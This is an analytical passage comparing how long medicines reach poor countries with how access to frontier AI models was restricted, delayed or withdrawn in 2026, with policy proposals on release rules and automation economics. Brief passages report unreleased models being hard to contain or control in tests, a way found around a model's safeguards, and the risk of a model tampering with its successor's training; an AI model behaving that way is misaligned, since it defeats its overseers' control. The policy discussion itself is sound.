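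By one estimate, treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014, and a prompt roll-out would have prevented 2.20 million. The slow roll-out therefore led to about 480,000 more deaths. This figure leaves out most of the people who died before 2004, because the prompt scenario assumes wide uptake only from that year. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* cites an estimate that more than 330,000 lives were lost from 2000 to 2005 because there was no timely programme. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some deaths twice.

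Many South Africans still died of HIV after the drugs became cheap. Of the adults who died of it in 2014, 42% knew they were infected but had never started treatment, and another 18% had never been diagnosed. Some were reluctant to start treatment and others couldn't get it, so a lower price would have done little for either group.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The first injection of a COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial came eleven months after the virus's genome was published. A year after that injection, 69% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with 3.6% in low-income countries, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022).

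In 2020, before the trials were over, rich governments signed contracts for much of the early supply of Covid vaccines. COVAX, a pooled purchasing scheme, aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, and WHO set a target of 40% for every country. By early December 2021, 41 countries were short of the first target and 96 of the second. Besides rich countries' share of supply, Watson and colleagues mention manufacturers that failed to meet their COVAX contracts, doses that arrived unpredictably and close to expiry, and people who didn't want the vaccine.

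*COVID-19 Vaccines* argues that COVAX could have prevented hoarding by investing earlier in vaccine development. This is plausible, since a buyer who pays for research can ask to be among the first supplied. But COVAX was still raising money while rich governments were placing orders. By the end of June 2022, WHO's African region had received 625 million doses, two-thirds of them from COVAX, but it needed about 1.56 billion to vaccinate 70% of its people.

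Watson and colleagues also estimated how many deaths a better supply would have averted. They fitted a transmission model to excess deaths (deaths above the normal level) in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. For each country that missed a target, they increased its vaccinations by a constant factor throughout the year so that it just reached the target. In the model, the vaccines given averted 19.8 million deaths in the first year. Meeting COVAX's target would have averted another 156,900, and meeting WHO's another 599,300.

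Meeting the 40% vaccination target would have added only 3% to the lives saved worldwide, but in low-income countries it would have more than doubled them, from about 180,000 to 380,000. This is a modest test of fairness, because 40% is far below the 69% that rich countries reached. The model also scales up each country's actual programme, so the extra doses come late wherever the real ones did. Doses in early 2021 would probably have saved more people. However, the model takes no doses from rich countries to supply poor ones, so it doesn't measure what sharing a fixed supply would have achieved.

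The death counts behind these figures are weak. Many poor countries don't register most deaths, and Watson and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates from another model, *The Economist*'s. When they used officially reported COVID-19 deaths instead, the number of lives saved in low-income countries fell from 180,000 to about 20,000. Their range for the WHO target, 577,700 to 622,400, is therefore much too narrow. They also assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, which probably makes the 19.8 million too high.

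### Lenacapavir

Gilead's lenacapavir, injected twice a year, was 96% to 100% effective at preventing HIV infection in large trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for this use in June 2025, and its American list price is $28,218 a year, according to ABC News' *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income countries* (2026).

Generic manufacturers started much earlier than they had with HIV treatment. In October 2024, eight months before the American approval, Gilead gave six of them royalty-free voluntary licences to make the drug and sell it in 120 countries. In September 2025 Dr. Reddy's Laboratories, an Indian company, agreed with three health organisations to sell it for $40 a year from 2027, and the Gates Foundation promised another manufacturer advance funding and guaranteed orders, according to the O'Neill Institute (2025). These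 deals moved much of the risk from manufacturers to donors.

The FDA tentatively approved Dr. Reddy's generic lenacapavir on 2 November 2026, which lets American aid programmes buy it while Gilead's patent lasts. The first delivery had reached Zambia by 25 November, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). That was somewhat earlier than planned. Gilead's version had arrived in sub-Saharan Africa a year before, and Gilead had promised to supply it at no profit until generic manufacturers could meet demand.

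Many people can remain unprotected after a medicine is first delivered. *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes a figure of more than 125,000 people in Africa who had started on lenacapavir by early November. In July, a Gilead executive expected 600,000 users by the end of the year. The United States and the Global Fund aim to reach 3 million people through 2028, while UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) estimates that 20 million need preventive drugs.

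Lenacapavir for 20 million people would cost $800 million a year at $40 per person, not counting clinics and testing, and $564 billion at the American list price. Even the smaller sum is about 11% of all international funding for HIV in 2025, which fell 18% in one year to $7.3 billion. Donors can also choose whom to leave out. The United States does not support the roll-out in South Africa, where about eight million people have HIV. The programme there started in June 2026 with a goal of reaching 30,000 people.

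A small gap in manufacturing could cause further delay. Under the approved regimen, each new user has to take four lenacapavir tablets over the first two days, along with the first injections. *Lenacapavir* (2026), by the campaign group Make Medicines Affordable, reports that generic manufacturers seem reluctant to make the tablets because each user needs them only once. One manufacturer assumed that others would supply them, and Gilead considered supplying them the licensees' responsibility. Nobody had published a plan to guarantee the supply, so a country could have plenty of cheap injections but be unable to start new patients on them.

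Gilead's licence for lenacapavir leaves out most of Latin America, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, where people took part in the trials. More than one in four new HIV infections occur in excluded countries and territories, according to UNAIDS figures cited in Make Medicines Affordable's *No Borders, No Barriers*. Gilead offers tiered prices to middle-income countries outside the licence. Health Policy Watch's *New HIV Frontier* (2026) reports that Brazil's health minister rejected Gilead's offer, saying the price was ten times what Indonesia and Thailand were paying. Brazil chose a rival injection, cabotegravir, which has to be given every two months. UNAIDS reported that Brazil was considering a compulsory licence for lenacapavir.

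In September 2026 Gilead made a deal with the Pan American Health Organization, which buys medicines jointly for the region. Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) criticizes the announcement for omitting the price, quantities and delivery dates. A poor Brazilian may therefore wait longer than an equally poor Zambian, because the access rule depends on the country's average income rather than the patient's.

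Lenacapavir's quick spread to generic manufacturers is still unusual. American regulators approved cabotegravir for HIV prevention in December 2021, and its maker doesn't expect generic versions until 2028. But companies may be starting to plan for access earlier. Merck has licensed seven manufacturers to supply 129 countries with a monthly preventive pill, although the final trial won't finish until the second half of 2027.

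### Which steps AI could shorten

A newly discovered drug has to be tested in trials, approved, manufactured, bought and delivered before it helps a patient. AI could shorten some of these steps a great deal and others hardly at all. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He acknowledged that clinical trials are slow, but argued that this is largely because many drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of evidence to detect any benefit.

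Lenacapavir supports his argument, since a trial can quickly show that a drug prevents nearly every infection. The benefit of a drug against ageing is harder to show. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so a drug that completely stopped ageing, without reversing it, would make that risk only about 8% lower after one year than it would have been without the drug, and 50% lower after eight years. Even a perfect drug of this kind would therefore need a long or very large trial, unless regulators accepted other evidence, such as changes in the blood. A trial could show the benefit of a treatment that made old people biologically younger much sooner.

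Evidence from trials of AI-designed drugs is promising but limited. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published trial results for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, after using AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule. The trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. On average, patients taking 60 mg once a day gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial was too small and short to show whether patients live longer.

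Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% had succeeded in the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is roughly the usual rate, though the sample was small. At that point, AI seemed to be producing safer molecules faster, but it did not yet seem better at choosing which diseases they would help.

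AI would save less time in approval and manufacture. The US approved lenacapavir about a year after its first trial results, and AI could help companies prepare applications for approval and help regulators check them. Dr. Reddy's took two years to get from a licence to an approved injection, and AI might help chemists develop a production process faster. It would help less with the missing tablets, because manufacturers already know how to make them but see little profit in it.

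Buying and delivering medicines depends mostly on money, staff and political decisions. A nurse has to test each lenacapavir user for HIV before every injection, because the virus can become resistant to the drug in someone already infected. AI could help her read results or predict how many doses her clinic will need, but someone still has to employ her and supply the clinic. If AI had invented the HIV drug combinations in a single day in 1996, most patients in poor countries would still have waited just as long afterwards to get them.

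Faster invention could lengthen the lag for some medicines. If AI produces 50 years of new treatments in ten years, health ministries will have five times as many each year to assess, buy and teach their staff to use. If their capacity stays fixed, waits will get longer, as they do in Levy Yeyati's retraining queue. Economic growth from AI could pay for more capacity, but only if some of the money reaches those ministries.

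Amodei was less confident about distribution than about invention, but he thought it reasonable to expect perhaps half of AI's health benefits to reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. HIV treatment spread far more slowly. World coverage was 6.6% after nine years and about a quarter after 14. Lenacapavir could spread as fast as he forecast if donors pay for it, since 10 million users by 2035 would be half of those who need preventive drugs. His forecast is possible, but only if the arrangements behind lenacapavir become standard for new medicines.

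### How AI differs from a medicine

An AI service could spread much faster than any of these medicines. A company can copy a model in minutes, and a user with a phone and an internet connection needs no cold storage or nurse. Running the model still takes chips and electricity, so supply can run short, but the company doesn't have to build a factory before it can serve Zambia. It can also charge poor countries less, as drug companies do.

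The owner can also withdraw an AI service much faster than a medicine. Most people use the strongest models over the internet, on computers the developer controls or rents, so the developer can cut off a user or a whole country immediately. A person vaccinated against COVID-19 keeps some protection whatever happens to the supplier, and a lenacapavir injection works for six months. HIV treatment is closer to AI, because patients need it every day. *Long-Term Costs and Health Impact of Continued Global Fund Support* estimated that if the patients it modelled had stopped treatment in 2011, all of them would have died by 2020, with 860,000 deaths in 2012 alone. But clinics hold stocks of pills, which gives them some time to find another supplier.

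An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is more like a stock of medicine. Its developer can stop releasing new versions but can't take back the copies people already have. A country that lost access to AI could also go on making or buying a drug that AI had helped to invent, but its patients would have had to wait for trials, factories and clinics before they could first get it.

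The reasons for refusing access also differ. Drug companies leave out countries like Brazil mainly because they hope to charge them more, and a government can respond with money, a rival product or a compulsory licence. None of these would necessarily secure access to an AI model that its owner considers too dangerous to sell. A compulsory licence lets another manufacturer use a patent, which helps with drugs because the details of a patented drug are public, but the trained parameters of a closed model are secret.

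## Who could use the strongest AI models in 2026

Until 2026, the main American AI companies usually sold their best finished models to any paying customer in the countries they served. In 2026, the companies and the US government began withholding the strongest models from most people, at first because the models had become so good at breaking into computers.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. A criminal with the same ability could have attacked banks, hospitals or power grids, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start.

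No law required this. Anthropic chose the users itself and gave them access for defensive security work. There were eleven launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, an average of about $2 million per organisation. After that, the price would be $25 per million tokens (fragments of text a little shorter than a word) of input and $125 per million of output.

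On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to such organisations is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours suppliers of widely used software over organisations like the health ministry of a small country, whose records system matters a great deal to a few million people. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. About 200 organisations had them, which is at most one in a thousand of those expected to need them.

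In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed its position. The public release came nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but it was of a restricted version. Fable 5 passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, so a biologist with a legitimate question may get a weaker answer. The Glasswing partners were to get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

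### The June directive

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

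The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad.

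*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. American export law can treat a foreigner's use of a controlled technology inside the United States as an export. A company in Chicago whose software passed requests to Fable 5 might therefore have had to check which of its employees were foreign.

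The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that much weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, foreign attackers could already get elsewhere everything the order kept from them. Anthropic is not neutral on this, but the government has published no evidence against the claim.

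Some observers suspected a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company would not agree to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its model as too dangerous to release. Users could neither find out which explanation was right nor appeal the order.

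On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners", American organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to report quickly on new ways around its safeguards. It also added a filter that blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

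A 19-day gap in access is very short compared with the 19 years that HIV treatment took to reach half of the people who needed it. But a government can withdraw an AI model from every user in the world in one evening, which no government has ever done with HIV drugs.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On the same day that some American organisations got Mythos 5 back, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies. According to Quartz (2026), two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had requested the limited release, though they did not order it. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to design a scheme for companies to voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release, but the scheme did not exist yet. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI described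 its participation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

The word "voluntary" needs some qualification. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the participants' names with the government, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. Such approval is much closer to a licence. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had also seen what the government could do to a company whose safeguards it distrusted.

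OpenAI objected to making this process permanent because it kept the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. The company planned a general release within weeks. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, who calls the arrangement "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". The process had no published criteria and no way to appeal. The planned replacement may be no more open. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the executive order called for a classified process to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. A firm that lost access because of such a decision might never learn the reason.

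Meanwhile it became normal to release one version to the public and a stronger one to approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply and qualify. An application process is fairer than an invitation because people outside the company's existing contacts can apply, but the company still decides who qualifies.

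### Models that outsiders cannot use

By November, no outside customer could use the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed that anyone could release them safely.

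Some of the companies' staff thought the problem was fixable, some wanted to stop training new models, and others considered keeping future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't by itself make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. No law requires either company to release a model, so the public could wait indefinitely.

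| Event in 2026 | Who decided | Basis | Who had access | Wait for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic | Its own terms | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | 9 weeks, for a restricted version |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | US Commerce Department | Unpublished export-control order | Nobody, then some US organisations from 26 June | Until 1 July |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Voluntary agreement | About 20 approved companies | Weeks, by OpenAI's plan |
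| Unreleased models, November | Anthropic and OpenAI | No duty to release | The companies themselves | Unknown |

People can benefit from a model that they can't use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and anyone can now read the proof. Similarly, a company could use a secret model to discover a drug and then sell it to everyone. But the company would decide which diseases the model worked on, so a health ministry that wanted help with a neglected tropical disease would have to persuade the company.

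The companies also have a growing use for their own models. The investment firm Situational Awareness estimated in a leaked letter that about a third of all Claude use was by Anthropic itself, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year (reproduced in AdamYedidia 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). The estimate could be well off, but a company that gets this much value from using its own model has less need to sell it.

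### How far behind everyone else is

Estimates of the lag between internal and public models are weak. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for a few weeks before announcing it, and Fable 5 reached the public roughly three months after that use began. Observers often guess that the lag is about six months, but companies rarely publish when they finish training a model. They also keep changing models before release, so customers may get a different version from the one staff used.

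Another problem is that this lag can be measured only for models that a company eventually releases. If Anthropic releases one model after three months and withholds another forever, the average known lag is three months. The average therefore understates the delay most when companies are withholding the most.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is easier to measure, because researchers can test both. The research group Epoch AI and Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, both put it at about four months. People shut out of closed models by a company or government therefore have a fairly good substitute, if they have the chips to run an open-weight model or can pay someone who does. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that Chinese developers were already releasing open-weight models to rival Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Fable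 5 falls back on.

However, the four-month lag is behind the best *public* closed models. If those are three to seven months behind the models inside the companies, users of open-weight models are seven to eleven months behind the people with the best access. The lag may also be longer than the four-month average for some skills. In June Anthropic expected that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, which would be 8 to 14 months after it announced Mythos Preview.

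A constant lag in months can turn into a growing gap in ability. Suppose that some measure of ability, such as the length of the tasks that an AI system can finish, doubles every $d$ months. Someone with the newest model is then ahead of someone $L$ months behind by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

If ability doubles once a year, a four-month delay before release makes a company's newest model 26% more capable than the one the public can use. If ability doubles every four months, the newest model is twice as capable, and if it doubles every two months, four times as capable. Keeping the gap at 26% in that last case would require cutting the delay to about three weeks. Companies that use AI to speed up their own research could therefore widen their lead over the public without delaying releases any longer than they do now.

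How much unequal access to the strongest models matters depends on what people use AI for. A child learning algebra needs a tutor that is good enough, and loses little if a bank has a better model. But a small firm bidding against the bank, or a hospital defending its network against an attacker, can be worse off if the bank or the attacker gets a better model, even if its own has improved.

### Agentic inequality

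Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and opportunity that arise because some people have more or better AI agents than others. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as negotiating a contract or writing and testing a program. They distinguish three dimensions of this inequality: the availability, quality and quantity of agents.

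The events of 2026 affected the availability, quality and quantity of access to the strongest models. During the June shutdown, nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5. The public has had access since then, but in fields such as cybersecurity it gets lower quality than Anthropic's vetted partners do. How much people can use a model depends mainly on money and chips. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week, and after that they had to pay based on usage.

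Prices create very large differences in how much people can use the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, launched at $30 per million tokens of output. Someone living on $3 a day could buy 100,000 tokens with a day's income, about the length of a novel. That would be plenty for a student's questions but too little for an agent that works through the night and writes millions of tokens of notes and code. A large firm could run thousands of these agents at once.

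Unlike the other dimensions, quantity can partly make up for lower quality. A company with a thousand slightly older agents may accomplish more than a person with a single new one. Rules that give everyone the same model would therefore still leave large inequalities, because equal bargaining power also depends on how much computing each person can afford.

### The security argument

There is good reason to restrict a model when it helps attackers more quickly than it helps defenders. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while the defender has to find it, write a patch and get it installed everywhere. The first roughly 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and Anthropic believed that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck. A few months of restricted access give defenders time to fix flaws before everyone else gets the model.

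People without access also benefit, because the partners maintain operating systems, browsers and other software that almost everyone uses. A shopkeeper in Malawi with an updated phone is safer even though she can't use Mythos herself. A short restriction for security is therefore easier to defend than a drug company's refusal to sell in Brazil. The arrangement works much less well for software that only one country or hospital uses, because no partner has a reason to look for its flaws.

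The benefit is also temporary. If other developers catch up within a year and some publish their models' parameters, the restriction can only delay attacks. A restriction that lasts much longer than that mostly affects people who obey the rules. Defenders who never had access would then face the attackers' new tools without having had time to prepare.

Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The June order treated a Russian hacker and a British nurse the same, and it would have left an American criminal with full access if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that the administration was willing to export advanced chips to China while barring the British from American models. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. Both reacted within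 hours of the order, but their objections are hard to rebut because the government never explained why it had included allies.

Foreign governments and firms may also become warier of relying on American models. A German hospital group that builds its records system on one now knows that the US government can cut off its access by letter on a Friday evening. It could sign up with a second American supplier, but OpenAI limited its own model two weeks later at the same government's request. An open-weight model, which is quite likely to be Chinese, may be weaker, but nobody can withdraw it. Programmes in which states offer AI access to other countries face the same doubt about whether the access will last. Restrictions meant to protect the American lead could therefore drive customers away from American companies.

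All of this is consistent with giving governments the power to stop a release. Anthropic itself wants the government to have this power, under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could require the government to state the danger, allow an appeal and set a date when the restriction ends unless officials renew it. Those conditions would have helped users in June whether or not the danger was real.

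### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became convinced during 2026 that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down, though not for stopping. He is well aware that delay does harm, and mentions there that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to develop better ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own, and Amodei has said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines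 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The best-supported objection is that such a wait would slow AI progress very little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during each wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

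Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results from the AI Futures Project itself. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both analyses rest on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones and an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day version extremely inadequate. Over six more generations of Claude, the waits would total only 84 days.

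A short delay can still be worthwhile. About 21 million people, or 0.26% of the world's population, would die of all causes in 126 days. In Bostrom's example, the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, so a 126-day delay would lower it by almost two percentage points. Even someone who counts only people alive today should therefore accept this delay and favor a longer one.

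But Amodei's rule would not give the public access to any model. A company could train a model, wait 90 days and then use it for its own research for years without selling it to anyone. From the first day, it could also use the model for other purposes, such as designing drugs or advising on its own investments.

### Patel's release rule

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel proposed an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). Under his proposal, no company could use a model to build its successor until that model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Companies could take as long as they needed to add safeguards before release. The public version could refuse dangerous requests, and could also refuse to help with advanced AI research so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up.

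Anthropic's 2026 releases give an idea of how Patel's rule would work. Patel would treat Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so under the rule it could have started using Mythos for AI research on 7 September, or later that month if the June shutdown had paused the waiting period. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5, so it would have had to develop Fable 5.1 without any help from Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It could have used older models, as under Amodei's rule, but it would have had a strong reason to release Fable 5 to the public quickly.

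The rule would leave some gap between companies and the public, because a company could still own a stronger model that it had not released. But it could not use that model to make further progress, so the best model doing AI research would always have been available to the public, in some version, for at least three months. This would prevent a company from secretly using each of several generations of models to build the next while its customers still had the first.

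Patel expects this to happen without a rule. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, interfaces, contracts and legal advice, which distracts from research. Each release may also provoke more public anger as people lose jobs. If a company expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models, it may stop selling the best ones. The argument depends on how much companies still need customers' money to pay for chips, a need that could shrink if investors were confident enough to pay instead.

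He answers people who consider the strongest models too dangerous to release by saying that using them to build their successors is even more dangerous. He compares a company that withholds a model but uses it this way to someone who thinks a pit bull is unsafe for the park and so leaves it at home with the baby. If a company's monitoring can't catch a model helping a customer make a biological weapon, he argues, the company can't rely on it to catch the model tampering with its successor's training.

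The comparison works for a model that disobeys its makers, but less well for one that obeys anyone. A few thousand vetted employees are unlikely to ask for a biological weapon, but a few of a company's hundreds of millions of customers will, and one success could kill a great many people. A model might therefore be reasonably safe for supervised research inside a company but unsafe to sell. Under Patel's rule, the company would have to give up that research or find safeguards that hold against every customer, and Anthropic doubts that perfect safeguards are possible today. Because the 90 days would start only at release, competition would also push companies to judge their safeguards ready too soon. This is the most serious objection to the rule, and meeting it would require an independent test before release.

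Patel also hopes that public use would reveal problems before the model started on its successor. AdamYedidia, who otherwise finds the proposal very convincing, doubts that three months without trouble would be much evidence of safety. That evidence would be especially weak if the public version refused to do AI research, because customers would never see how the model behaves at the task that worries Patel most. They would still find many faults that a company's testers had missed, and voters and governments would learn what AI could do at about the same time as the companies did.

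Patel's rule would also increase the government's power. An order like the one in June would stop a company's research as well as its sales, because the company would have to release a model to the public before using it to build the next one. This power might be useful in an emergency, but under the informal arrangements of 2026 it would also let officials hold back a company they disliked and favour its rivals.

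Such a law would have to define public release carefully. A company could comply with a loose definition by selling a few hundred subscriptions at $10,000 a month, or by selling only to Americans. Legislators could require the company to offer the model in every country where it sold the previous one, on similar terms and in reasonable quantities. Even then, customers would be able to use the model but would get no share of the profits from it.

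## Who owns the income when machines do all the work

Most people get their share of a growing economy through wages, even if they own no part of the companies they work for. The fullest argument that full automation would end this is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Patel, the podcast host who proposed the release rule. They are responding to the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past but will probably be true in the future.

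### Hammers and hands

Capital is everything productive apart from labour, such as machines, buildings and software. A carpenter's first hammer is very useful, but a third adds almost nothing because she has only two hands. As owners of capital accumulate hammers, each one therefore earns less, and carpenters can charge more because hands are scarce.

Owners can even lose by investing. Trammell and Patel imagine a desert where a few people own all the oases. Any one of them gains by digging another well. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and they earn less in total than before. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when extra capital lowers capital's share of income in this way, and gross substitutes when it raises that share.

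A standard production function covers both possibilities:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{2}{3}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Capital and labour are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, owners get a third of income and workers two-thirds, which is close to the usual split. The table, calculated from this formula, shows what happens if capital grows while the technology and the number of workers stay the same. Each cell gives the wage, starting from 100, followed by capital's share of income.

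| Capital | Complements ($\sigma = 0.5$) | Substitutes ($\sigma = 2$) | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 33% | 100, 33% | 100, 33% |
| 2 | 144, 20% | 114, 41% | 100, 50% |
| 10 | 204, 5% | 172, 61% | 100, 83% |
| 100 | 223, 0.5% | 400, 83% | 100, 98% |

With complements, doubling the capital stock raises wages by 44% and cuts the owners' total income by 28%. With perfect substitutes, extra machines don't change wages, because no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to use a machine that does the same job. In the column for $\sigma = 2$, workers' wages quadruple even though their share of income falls from 67% to 17%. Trammell and Patel's claim is about shares, and they accept that wages might be very high after full automation.

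In rich countries, capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. New technology let each worker use more machines about as fast as owners built them, which kept the share from falling towards zero as it does for complements in the table. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also point out that if machines could already replace workers, investment alone could have sustained growth, and better technology would have kept raising the growth rate. But the leading economies have grown fairly steadily for centuries.

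Full automation here means that machines are abundant and can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, without human labour. AI that did 95% of all work would not meet this definition. The remaining 5% would limit how much the rest could produce, so the people who could do it might earn a great deal, and labour's share of income could even rise.

### How unequal incomes could become

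The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is half the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by the average income. At a Gini of 0.42, two random people's incomes differ on average by 84% of the mean. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| What is distributed | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
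| US income, before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Income in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US public shares | Well over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation | Perhaps 0.95 |

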